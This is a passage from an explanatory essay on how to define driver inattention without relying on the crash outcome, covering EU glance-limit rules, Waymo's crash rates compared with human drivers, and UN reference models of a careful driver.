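Another way to avoid circularity is to decide, before anyone knows how the drive ended, what the driver must attend to. Researchers have proposed several such standards, and they lead to different conclusions about whether the driver who looked at the navigation screen for 1.2 seconds while following another car at 50 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds was inattentive.

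*A conceptual framework and taxonomy for understanding and categorizing driver inattention* defines inattention as a mismatch between how a driver allocates resources, such as vision, to various activities and the allocation that safe driving demands. In principle, an investigator could compare the two without mentioning a crash.

An earlier example from the lead author, Johan Engström, shows why this is attractive. In *Understanding attention selection in driving* (2011), he imagines a lorry driver who is talking on the phone and needs to change lanes. While the driver checks his mirror, a queue builds up ahead, and he drives into it. Engström asks whether the mirror check was inattention. The lane change required the driver to look at the mirror and the queue required him to look ahead, and he could not do both at once. That is a mismatch under the mismatch definition, but it would be harsh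 to call the mirror check a failure. Postponing the lane change might have been wiser, though he had no obvious reason to do so before the queue formed.

Whether the driver looking at the navigation screen was inattentive depends on what "demands" means. If it means what was actually happening on the road, the demand rose sharply when the car ahead braked, and the mismatch lasted for the remaining 0.8 seconds of the glance. If the car ahead had not braked, the same glance would probably have involved no mismatch. This judgement no longer depends on the collision, which is an improvement, but it still depends on an event that the driver could not foresee.

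The alternative is to include what might have happened, but then somebody has to decide which possibilities count. The framework does not settle this, because it is meant to define concepts and leaves a separate coding scheme to set the rules for applying them to recordings.

### Minimum required attention

The Swedish researchers Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström offer a more specific standard in *Minimum Required Attention* (2017). They start from the idea that drivers need only enough information about the road to keep a good enough picture of the situation. Drivers are inattentive only if they gather less than that, whether or not they are also doing something else. A driver who eats a sandwich on an empty road may therefore be fully attentive.

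*Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* (Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues, 2021) explains how this works at a junction. A driver approaches a main road and intends to drive straight across. Traffic could come from either side, so the driver must check both directions. The driver must do this between the point where they can see along the main road and the point just before the car enters it.

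Suppose the driver looks right and their gaze happens to land on a cyclist riding away. A system that records only gaze direction would log a glance away from the road ahead. An analyst who records what the driver looked at would write "cyclist", although the cyclist is irrelevant to the crossing. Under Kircher and Ahlström's standard, the driver has checked for traffic from the right, as required. The check counts even if the road is empty, because drivers also need to know when nothing is coming.

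A driver who never looks left has failed the standard even if no car is there. If a driver makes both checks properly and is then hit by a car that comes round a bend too fast, they have still met the standard. The definition is therefore not circular, because it does not depend on whether the driver crashes.

The standard works less well for the navigation screen. Kircher, Kujala and Ahlström (2020), in *On the Difference Between Necessary and Unnecessary Glances*, write that traffic rules and sight lines usually determine what a junction requires of a driver, but that requirements involving other moving vehicles are less clearly defined. How often a driver must look at a car 1.5 seconds ahead is one of these requirements. Kircher and colleagues also count a glance as necessary if the driver needs it to find the way, so a look at the navigation screen could be part of driving, but that would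 not make it necessary at that moment.

Ahlström and others have turned the theory into an algorithm that gives a driver a store of attention, called a buffer, for each place they need to look. The buffer for the mirrors, for instance, fills while the driver looks at them and drains while the driver looks elsewhere. If any buffer runs empty, the algorithm classes the driver as inattentive. Some buffers appear only where needed, such as at a slip road where other cars may join.

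Whether the driver counts as attentive depends on the size of the buffer. If the buffer for the road ahead holds two seconds and drains in real time, the 1.2-second glance leaves 0.8 seconds, and the driver is attentive. If engineers shrink it to one second because the gap is short, it runs out just before the driver looks up, and the driver is inattentive. With either size, the classification would not depend on whether the driver crashed, but the theory does not determine which size is right.

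### Attention as appropriate uncertainty

Kujala and Lappi try to derive the limit from how the brain works. They assume that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will detect and corrects itself when a prediction is wrong. While a driver looks away, the brain has only its predictions about the road, and these become less certain over time. The car ahead is probably still moving at the same speed, but it might have slowed.

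Attentive drivers, on this account, have an appropriate degree of uncertainty. Kujala and Lappi give three signs of this:

- The driver looks back when uncertainty reaches the most they will tolerate.
- The driver looks back when the worst development they consider possible would use up their safety margin, however improbable it is.
- After a surprise, the driver lets uncertainty grow faster and looks back sooner the next time.

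One consequence is that an attentive driver feels uncertain sooner than an inattentive one, because they imagine more of the things that could happen.

The second sign can give a number for the navigation screen. Assume, as before, that the driver needs 1.0 second to respond and can brake at 7 m/s². The longest safe glance then depends on how hard the driver thinks the car ahead might brake, starting at the moment they look away. If it brakes at a rate b from speed v, the follower can travel the original gap plus the difference between the two braking distances before having to brake:

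longest glance = (gap + v² / 2b − v² / (2 × 7)) / v − 1.0

| Hardest braking the driver considers possible | Longest safe glance |
|---|---|
| 7 m/s² (an emergency stop) | 0.5 s |
| 5 m/s² | 0.9 s |
| 3 m/s² (firm but ordinary braking) | 1.8 s |

The 1.2-second glance was appropriate only if the driver could rule out braking harder than about 4 m/s². That might be a fair assumption on a clear road with no junctions, but not on a busy street with pedestrians.

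This account is the most informative of the three for this case, because it identifies what the driver would have had to believe. But the difficulty is now deciding how much uncertainty a driver should tolerate. A reckless driver may tolerate a great deal and never imagine an emergency stop, and so look back exactly when they reach their own threshold. Kujala and Lappi therefore require the threshold to be appropriate for the situation. They acknowledge that this norm still has to be well defined, and claim only that their approach is a promising way to define it.

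If the strictest row applied, drivers who follow 1.5 seconds behind another car could hardly check a mirror. One could reasonably blame the short gap rather than the glance. Setting an attention standard also requires deciding how closely people may follow.

### Trying the standards on a motorway

Kircher and colleagues studied how much drivers need to look ahead by letting them block their own vision. Twenty-five experienced drivers drove a familiar 14-kilometre stretch of motorway near Linköping in Sweden, where the speed limit is 110 km/h. They drove it three times normally, without knowing what the study was about, and then three times wearing glasses that went dark when they pressed a switch. The researchers asked them to darken the glasses as often as they could without endangering anyone. A safety driver with a second set of controls sat beside each driver.

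Two participants never blocked their vision, and a third had technical problems. The other 22 did so 4,234 times in 8.4 hours, or about once every seven seconds. These periods of blocked vision lasted on average three times as long as the drivers' ordinary glances away from the road ahead. They varied considerably with the manoeuvre and how close other traffic was.

The share of time spent on ordinary glances away was much steadier, at 24.9% in normal driving and 21.7% when drivers were also blocking their vision. If those glances had only filled spare time, we would expect drivers to give them up once they could use that time to block their vision with the glasses. Most of the glances were therefore probably necessary, such as mirror checks. This is good evidence against treating all time with eyes off the road as distraction.

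How long the drivers chose to block their vision is weaker evidence about how much attention safety requires. They stopped looking when they felt they could, and drivers are sometimes wrong about that. Overconfident drivers would block their vision for longer, which would make safe driving seem to require less attention than it does. The drivers had been told not to rely on the safety driver, but having one in the car may have reassured them anyway.

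Scoring the traffic also required judgement. One person made all the ratings of how close other vehicles were, which avoided differences between raters but doesn't show whether someone else would have given the same ratings.

Ahlström and colleagues know of no straightforward way to determine when a driver has looked at something enough. Eye trackers cannot measure what drivers notice from the corner of the eye, and in some situations drivers may not need to look directly. An analyst also has to infer the purpose of each glance manually. When a driver looks over a shoulder for overtaking traffic, the eye tracker may register a glance at the guardrail. Coding the glance as "guardrail" is reliable but almost certainly misses why the driver looked, while coding it as "checked for traffic" is probably right but relies on the analyst's interpretation. Ahlström and colleagues therefore recommend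 fixing the coding rules in advance and checking agreement between analysts.

Somebody must still decide what a driver has to do, but a standard can be useful even though somebody chose it. A speed limit of 50 km/h is also a choice, and it is useful because it applies equally to drivers who crash and drivers who don't, and because officials can check whether those who break it crash more often. Researchers can test an attention standard, such as a two-second limit on glances away from the road, in the same way. As long as they don't apply it only after crashes, they can reject it if drivers who fail it turn out to be no more likely to crash.

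Knowing whether a driver met a standard of attention is not enough to determine what caused a particular crash. A driver who forgot to look left and was then hit from the right was inattentive, but looking left would not have prevented the crash.

### Glance limits in law

Lawmakers have mostly avoided these difficulties by timing the driver's gaze. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) set out when a car must warn a distracted driver. At 50 km/h or more, the warning must come once the driver has looked at a defined area for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Manufacturers may add up to 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that they have declared in advance.

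The defined area is roughly everything more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level, including the driver's lap and the gear lever. By default it leaves out the windows, the windscreen and a 10-degree border around them. According to Europalov, a Norwegian guide to European law, the rule covers all new vehicles of the relevant types from 7 July 2026. In 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on this rule by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026).

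The older American limits apply to the design of screens. NHTSA's voluntary guidelines recommend that most glances last no more than two seconds and that the glances needed for one task total no more than 12 seconds.

Unlike the research definitions, limits like these are objective. A camera system can apply them without information about what the driver was thinking or whether a crash followed, and two engineers with the same recording should reach the same answer. The limits can also detect some of the worst lapses. In the Tempe crash, the Uber operator looked down for about five seconds and looked up one second before the impact. A warning after 3.5 seconds would have come 2.5 seconds, or 49 metres, before the impact. If she had taken 1.5 seconds to respond and then braked at 7 m/s², the car would have slowed from 71 km/h to about 38 km/h before reaching Elaine Herzberg.

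These limits are objective, but they do not take the traffic into account. Even a glance much longer than the one at the navigation screen could end in a crash before the European warning sounded. If the car ahead made an emergency stop just as the driver looked down, the driver would hit it at full speed after 2.5 seconds, a second before the warning. The speed bands are also crude. A driver at 49 km/h can look down for 82 metres before the car has to give a warning, but a driver at 50 km/h only for 49 metres.

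Stricter limits would produce more false alarms. Fredriksson and colleagues report that published methods of detecting distraction catch more than 80% of it, but their false-alarm rates can exceed 20%. Drivers would probably switch off a system that interrupted them so often. The European rule lets them do this, but the system comes back on the next time they start the car.

These rules can also miss repeated short glances. Each of the San Antonio driver's last glances at his screen satisfied the American two-second guideline. Under the European rule, whether the car warned him could depend on a setting that the manufacturer chooses. The car must not restart its count when the driver's eyes leave the defined area for only an instant, but the manufacturer can set that instant as short as 0.05 seconds. At that setting, each of his brief looks at the road would probably have restarted the count.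 With a longer setting, the car might have warned him. The screen's position also matters, because a screen mounted high on the dashboard may lie outside the defined area.

Euro NCAP has proposed testing cars with scripted sequences of glances between the road and the console over 10 to 15 seconds, which should detect behaviour like his. Fredriksson and colleagues say it is an open question when a driver becomes distracted during such a sequence. No limit on glances away from the road would have detected the Philadelphia driver's inattention in her last five seconds.

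## Comparing automated cars with the average human driver

Rules about glances matter only while a person has to watch the road. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task without a supervising driver, at least within set conditions, so nobody's attention can lapse. This makes it easy to conclude that automation would eliminate 94% of crashes, on the reasoning that human error accounts for that share and computers do not make human errors.

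This inference treats the critical reason as the only cause of a crash, an interpretation NHTSA warned against. It also depends on the assumption that automated cars make no mistakes. An automated car that never drives drunk can still misjudge a gap or take a wet bend too fast.

### Which errors would automation remove?

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined the second assumption in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* They sorted the drivers' errors in the US national survey into five kinds.

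| Kind of error | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, a blocked view | 23% with no other kind of driver error |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, sleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution | A wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrecting | 23% |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another driver's intentions | 17% |

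They imagined that every vehicle on the road was automated, with sensors that worked perfectly and software that never malfunctioned, but that these vehicles otherwise made the same choices as people. Such cars would avoid the crashes in the top two rows, or 33%. The other 67% could remain. (The last three rows add up to more than 67% because they overlap.)

Mueller and colleagues counted a crash as avoidable if the driver was incapacitated, for example by drink, whatever else went wrong, but counted a distracted driver's crash only if every error was one of perception. The driver who glanced at a navigation screen was also following too closely, which is a planning error, so that collision would fall among the 67% not counted as avoidable. Yet a car that monitored the road continuously would have stopped 7 m short with the same gap. The survey also didn't cover the early hours, when many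 drunk and sleepy people crash. For both reasons 33% looks low, though the generous assumption of perfect sensors pushes the figure up.

The industry objected to a different assumption. PAVE (2020), a coalition of automated-vehicle companies and advocacy groups, replied that programmers can make a car that never speeds or breaks traffic laws. It added the 38% of crashes involving those behaviours to the Institute's figure and arrived at 72%. (Its starting point was 34%, the figure in early reports such as Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study*.)

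PAVE was right that speeding is a choice and that a company can refuse to let its cars speed, but PAVE's calculation is too simple. The 38% consists of 23% for speeding and 15% for illegal manoeuvres, and Mueller (2022) notes in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* that one crash may have several such factors. Some of those drivers also made errors of prediction or control and might have crashed even at the speed limit.

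IIHS and PAVE disagreed less than the headlines suggested. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) says that the other two-thirds of crashes might still occur unless designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience, and PAVE said its members intended to do that. IIHS questioned whether they would keep to it when passengers were in a hurry. It also pointed to the Uber crash in Tempe, which was partly a failure of prediction, something that can happen even to a car that never drinks or texts.

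No amount of re-sorting old crashes could settle how automated cars would behave. By 2026 there was a driving record to look at.

### Crashes per mile

Automated cars can be compared with human drivers by the number of crashes per mile driven. This comparison doesn't require deciding what caused each crash or whether anyone was paying attention.

According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), the first studies comparing automated cars with human drivers covered fewer than 20 crashes each and did not agree, and a later study of 42 crashes found automated cars 15 to 4,000 times worse. Much of that gap probably came from the reporting rules. California required companies to report crashes that caused any damage, while most human drivers don't report minor damage such as a scratched bumper.

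In *Rise of the machines*, the Institute's July 2026 study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to compare automated and human drivers on equal terms. They began with the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, covering July 2021 to December 2024, and had 977 incidents after merging duplicates. They then dropped incidents on private property, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as running over small debris, which left 736.

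Three researchers then read the written account of each incident and asked whether "a reasonable person" would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's costly sensors and the company name on its door. The answer was yes if an airbag had gone off, and probably no if somebody complained of pain but left the scene. Two of the three had to agree on each case, and all three discussed the cases where this didn't happen. They judged 80 incidents reportable and 79 "maybe", and counted both.

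The comparison covers only Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, because no other company publishes its mileage. Its cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles (80 million km) with nobody at the wheel. Human drivers in the same four urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles. Both counts leave out motorways.

Waymo: 64 / 50 = 1.28 per million miles

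human drivers: 901,525 / 221,992 = 4.06 per million miles

Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). That is a bigger reduction than the 33% in the 2020 study, even though human drivers can hit Waymo's cars, whereas Mueller and colleagues assumed there were no human drivers. The two figures cover different roads and kinds of crash. Still, Waymo's record is hard to explain if its cars see better than people but otherwise drive like them.

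The rate does not show why Waymo's cars crash less. Texting does not distract them, but they may also drive more slowly or keep longer gaps, so none of the 68% can be attributed specifically to attention.

### Which crashes count

People still have to use judgement, but now to decide whether each crash belongs in the count rather than what caused it. The table shows the same Waymo record counted under four rules, with each result compared with the human rate of 4.06.

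| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Clearly or possibly reportable (the published rule) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Company's report notes police involvement | About 83 | 1.66 | 59% lower |
| Every crash the company had to report | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The third row is an estimate. Across all companies, the reports noted police involvement in 16% of the crashes that the researchers had judged not reportable, 42% of the "maybes" and 68% of the clear cases. The estimate assumes that the same percentages hold for Waymo. It fits the result of Waymo's own *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), which relied on whether the police were actually investigating and found a rate 57% lower over 7.1 million miles.

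The last row is unfair to Waymo because it compares all of Waymo's crashes, however minor, with only the reported crashes of human drivers. Human drivers have far more minor crashes than the police record. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a study of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco that estimated one crash of any kind every 15,414 miles, or 65 per million. Some of that study's assumptions may have inflated the figure, but it would have to be almost nine times too high to match Waymo's 7.45.

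Waymo would have had 203 crashes at the human rate. Its advantage would disappear only if the coders had wrongly excluded at least 139 (45%) of the 308 crashes they threw out. That seems very unlikely, so the finding that Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate is reliable, even if the exact percentage is not.

Counting only collisions also leaves out unsafe driving that doesn't cause one. Ahmed Banafa of San Jose State University raises this objection to the study covered in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), and mentions a traffic jam involving Waymos on the Fourth of July. The objection is partly fair, but police records don't count human drivers' near misses either.

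### Who hit whom

Running into the car ahead, as the driver does in the navigation example, is the type of crash most closely tied to inattention. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles at a rate 91% below the human rate, and were rear-ended at a rate 40% below it.

These percentages are based on very few crashes. Waymo cars struck another car from behind twice and were struck from behind 13 times. The confidence interval for striking another car runs from a 63% to a 98% reduction, so the advantage is real but its size is uncertain. The interval for being struck runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase, so chance could account for the difference. People have worried that automated cars brake oddly and cause other drivers to hit them. The study found no sign that they do this more than human drivers, but its data don't quite rule it out.

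Every crash of this kind between two human-driven cars has one striking car and one struck car, so the human average is an even split. The automated cars were the striking car in only two out of 15 crashes, and this comparison doesn't require mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) similarly compares the mix of crash types for every company that files reports, but it doesn't measure how often the cars crash. An uneven split can be misleading, however, because a car that braked for no reason would also be struck more often than it struck others.

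The researchers coded one judgement about cause, whether the automated car was the "primary contributor" to the crash. For Waymo's 64 crashes, they answered yes five times and maybe five times. If each crash has one primary contributor, an average driver in such crashes would be responsible for about half, so Waymo's ten out of 64 appears better than average. However, the researchers relied on accounts from the companies, often with parts blacked out, and nobody coded the human crashes in the same way.

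An automated car can also contribute to a crash without striking the other vehicle. Across all companies, the automated car was the striking vehicle in three of 53 front-to-rear crashes, but the researchers judged it the possible or likely primary contributor in seven, including at least four in which it had not struck the other vehicle. The 68% figure includes every crash regardless of who was responsible, so it isn't adjusted for companies whose cars are often hit by careless drivers.

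### Waymo's own figures

In September 2026 the company released results for 271.3 million miles (437 million km) driven up to the end of June. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that it had never before expressed them as a number of crashes avoided. Waymo gives these rates:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
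|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The 841 in Loupia's headline is a number of crashes with injuries, although the headline calls them injuries. It comes from multiplying the gap between the two rates by the distance:

(3.77 − 0.67) × 271.3 ≈ 841

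The number therefore depends as much on the benchmark as on Waymo's driving. To get the human rate of 3.77, Waymo started with police-reported crashes on ordinary streets. It then raised the rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported to police, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56, the reduction 74% and the number avoided about 514. The allowance is reasonable, but it is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting varies by location.

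Serious crashes need no adjustment for underreporting, because people seldom hide them. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had about three serious crashes, where average drivers would have had 58. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

The Institute and the company found similar reductions in injury crashes, 81% and 82%, but the crash rates behind those figures differ widely. The Institute's rates are 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, and the company's are both about two and a half times as high. The Institute left some minor injuries out of Waymo's rate and did not adjust the human rate for unreported crashes, and the effects of these two choices on the percentage reduction happened to cancel out. Both studies also use the same mileage data, which comes from Waymo, and follow a checklist of good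 practice that researchers from both organisations helped to write. Even so, two rather different ways of counting crashes both showed a large reduction, which is better evidence than either result alone.

Waymo's figures also show why the mix of crashes is a poor guide to safety. Waymo had 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than human drivers would have had, yet these make up about half of its injury crashes, compared with a sixth in the human benchmark. Their share is larger only because Waymo had 96% fewer intersection crashes.

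### Matching roads and hours

In San Francisco, the comparison depends heavily on which roads are included. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, while the Institute puts it at 1.27. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise the Institute's figure only to about 1.87. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from geography, because the Institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the busy streets it serves. Waymo's crash rate in the city is 90% lower than its own benchmark, and would be 64% lower than the Institute's adjusted figure. Waymo's benchmark is better in principle, since a taxi in a crowded centre should not be compared with a commuter in a suburb, but it relies on a model that Waymo's own researchers helped to build.

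The Institute found that Waymo's rate for all reportable crashes in San Francisco was 35% lower than the human rate, a much smaller difference than in Phoenix (76%) or Los Angeles (71%). In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result. The human figures support this. In San Francisco, 53% of recorded crashes involved an injury, compared with 43% in Los Angeles under the same state law, which suggests that many minor crashes in San Francisco go unrecorded. If San Francisco drivers had reported minor crashes in the same proportion as Los Angeles drivers, Waymo's advantage would have been about 47%.

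Neither comparison matches human and automated driving by time of day. In the Institute's study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. Waymo's cars may do more of their driving at night, when everyone's risk is higher, or they may handle darkness less well. The public records do not contain the hourly mileage needed to distinguish these explanations.

Automated cars can also travel empty, while a car with a human driver always has at least one person inside who could be injured. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 31 involved a car with no occupants, which lowers the company's injury rate without making its driving any safer. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

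### Taking out impaired and distracted drivers

Every figure so far compares Waymo with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, half asleep or reading a message. Some readers may prefer a comparison that excludes those drivers. Calculating the human crash rate without a particular group requires the group's share of the crashed cars, c, and its share of the miles driven, m.

rate without the group = overall rate × (1 − c) / (1 − m)

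Suppose that impaired drivers account for 10% of crashed cars, the share of crashes attributed to incapacitation in the 2020 study, and for 1% of miles, which is a guess. Human drivers have 406 crashed cars per 100 million miles. Removing the 41 with impaired drivers leaves 365 over 99 million miles, or 3.69 per million. Against that rate, Waymo's advantage falls from 68% to 65%.

The miles have to go as well, because the people who drove them are no longer in the comparison. Otherwise the remaining drivers would get credit for covering a distance they never drove. With drink this hardly matters, since the distance is so small. With distraction it matters enormously. In the larger American recording project, drivers were distracted before 68.3% of crashes but also during about 52% of ordinary driving. Treating that share of time as a share of miles gives the last two rows:

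| Human drivers in the comparison | Crashed cars per million miles | Waymo's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.06 | 68% |
| Impaired drivers' crashes removed | 3.65 | 65% |
| Impaired drivers' crashes and miles removed | 3.69 | 65% |
| Distracted drivers' crashes removed | 1.29 | 1% |
| Distracted drivers' crashes and miles removed | 2.68 | 52% |

Waymo has about half as many crashes per mile as attentive human drivers when both the crashes and the miles of distracted drivers are removed from the human figures. Removing only the crashes makes the human crash rate too low, and Waymo then appears no better than an attentive person. These figures are rough because the recorded crashes were not the same kind as those in police files. They also depend on what the researchers counted as distraction, and that definition is disputed.

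A human benchmark that excludes impaired drivers should leave out only the impaired driver's own car. If a drunk driver hits a sober one, the sober driver's crash should still count, because Waymo's total also includes crashes in which a drunk driver hit a Waymo.

Waymo says it does not publish a comparison with unimpaired drivers partly because nobody knows how far impaired people drive. The calculation above suggests that this is a minor obstacle. Whether impaired driving makes up 0.1% or 1% of mileage, the crash rate calculated for unimpaired drivers changes by less than 1%. The number of impaired drivers who crash matters more, especially in the worst crashes. Suppose drivers over the alcohol limit made up 30% of drivers in fatal crashes, the same as the share of road deaths that occur in crashes involving them. Excluding them would then reduce a 68% advantage over human drivers in fatal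 crashes to about 55%.

### Is it fair to subtract them?

People who would include every driver in the comparison want to know how automated cars would affect a city's crashes. Drunk drivers are part of existing traffic, and replacing them is one of the main benefits automated cars offer. Waymo gives this reason for including them, and points out that researchers evaluated automatic braking and stability control in the same way. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the association of US state road safety offices complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record. Removing drunk drivers from the human figures would also treat the two sides unequally, because Waymo's total includes the miles on which its software performed worst, and nobody proposes to leave those out.

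The opposing argument is that having fewer crashes than the general population is a low bar, because that population includes drunk drivers. Waymo's 2023 paper concedes that a lower crash rate than the general population's does not by itself show that a car is free of unreasonable risk, and Teoh and colleagues likewise write that it does not make a car "safe". Courts may also want a different standard. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* describes engineer Philip Koopman's proposal to judge liability by what an attentive and unimpaired "reasonable human driver" would have done. Waymo compares its software with a simulated driver of roughly that kind, but does so separately from its crash rate comparisons.

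Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, argues that most drivers believe they are better than average, so a car that merely beats the average may not seem safe enough to them. Most of these drivers could be right about being better than average. In the example above, impaired drivers raise the average crash rate to 4.06, while the people who drive the other 99% of the miles crash at a rate of 3.69. A sober person deciding whether to drive or take a Waymo should compare the Waymo with the lower figure.

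Strictly, a city deciding whether to license automated cars should compare them with the people who would otherwise have driven each trip, who may differ from the average driver. A Waymo that takes people home from bars may replace much worse drivers than average, and one that competes with taxis may replace better ones. The city should not compare the cars only with sober drivers, because it cannot choose to have only sober drivers. Waymo says that no public source gives crashes and mileage for taxi and ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

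## Comparing automated cars with a model of an attentive driver

A regulator deciding whether to allow a new automated car has no crash rate to go by, because the car has not yet driven the tens of millions of miles needed to calculate one. Even a fleet with an excellent crash rate could hit a cyclist whom any alert driver would have avoided. Regulators and developers therefore also compare the automated car with a reference driver model, which simulates how a sober person watching the road would respond in the same situation.

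Under ISO 34502, an international standard on testing automated cars, a developer can either limit how often the car does something hazardous or require it to prevent any accident that a competent and careful human could prevent, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022). European Union rules from 2022 set a target of the first kind, in accidents per hour. But *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that it is hard to prove a system has met such a target.

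### The careful driver in regulations

United Nations Regulation 157, approved in 2021, was the first to cover a system that takes over the whole driving task for part of a journey. It applies to automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, quote its central requirement that the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation refers to a simulated driver to judge which collisions are preventable, and describes this driver both as "skilled and attentive" and as "competent and careful".

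It offers two models of this driver and applies them to three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead moves aside to reveal a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes how the models handle a cut-in.

The first model has a fixed delay. The simulated driver ignores a car in the next lane until it has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that lane. Recognising the risk then takes 0.4 seconds, and starting to brake takes another 0.75. After these 1.15 seconds, the driver brakes if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding, and reaches full braking of 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6 seconds. (De Gelder and Op den Camp give this model a delay of 0.6 seconds, counted from the moment the cars are two seconds from colliding, so researchers evidently do not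 all implement it in the same way.)

The second model predicts where the other car is heading and brakes gently, at up to 4 m/s², when it calculates some risk. If a collision looks imminent, it brakes harder, at up to 6 m/s².

The delay matters because a model driver who reacts more slowly makes more collisions count as unpreventable. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h, and a car doing 70 km/h starts to cut in 15 metres ahead. The gap closes at 8.3 metres per second. When the fixed-delay driver starts braking, after 1.15 seconds, only 5.4 metres remain. That driver needs about 7 metres to lose the extra 30 km/h, so the cars collide. A driver who began braking after 0.9 seconds would have had 7.5 metres and just avoided the collision. An automated car that crashed here could therefore meet the standard even though a slightly quicker person would not have crashed.

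Britain has set a similar standard without specifying a reaction time. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. British courts already judge careless driving against what they would expect of a competent and careful driver.

An attentive driver also does more than avoid collisions. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that simulated tests concentrate on avoiding crashes and neglect the rest of good driving. They propose a framework to assess both, before approval and afterwards on the road.

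### Testing the UN models against real drivers

Olleja and colleagues tested both UN models on 38 near-crashes from the larger American recording project. In each, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the recorded driver had braked in time. They reconstructed the cars' movements from video, removed the driver's braking, and simulated how each model would respond. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision.

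| | Fixed-delay model | Gradual model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the real driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the real driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

The fixed-delay model crashed in three situations where ordinary drivers had avoided a crash. In all three, the other car moved across quickly. The model considers that car's position in its lane but not its sideways speed, and the model's delay is constant, whereas real drivers respond faster when they have less time.

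The gradual model avoided every collision, but Olleja and colleagues think it may be too cautious. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver did, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. An earlier study of German motorway traffic found that the model often braked for cars that never left their lane.

The sample may exaggerate this second fault. A careful driver who slowed as soon as the neighbouring car began to drift might have avoided a near-crash, so the project would not have recorded the event. A careful person might therefore brake as early as the model in some cases, but probably would not brake for a car two lanes away.

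If the modeled driver reacts too slowly, a regulator who relies on the model may approve a car that crashes where a careful person would not. A model that is too cautious may lead the regulator to reject a car for failing to prevent collisions that no person could have prevented.

The result also depends on how engineers describe the situation. Regulation 157 reduces each situation to a few numbers. For example, it treats a car that cuts in as keeping a constant speed. De Gelder and Op den Camp took several hundred examples of each situation from drone recordings of German motorways and simulated them twice, once as recorded and once simplified. The simplification changed the results significantly, and by different amounts for different driver models.

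Olleja and colleagues conclude that the models need substantial improvement to stay in regulations. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026), the EU project BERTHA has developed new models that represent the diversity of human drivers. These should help engineers simulate the traffic around an automated car, but someone would still have to decide which of those drivers is careful enough to serve as the standard.

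### Starting the clock at the surprise

Any model of a driver's response needs a starting point for timing, which is often unclear on real roads. Suppose a car approaches on a side road where it should give way, but drives straight out. The driver on the main road may have seen it for several seconds without braking, because there was no reason to expect it to pull out. Timing the response from when the car came into view would make an alert driver look very slow.

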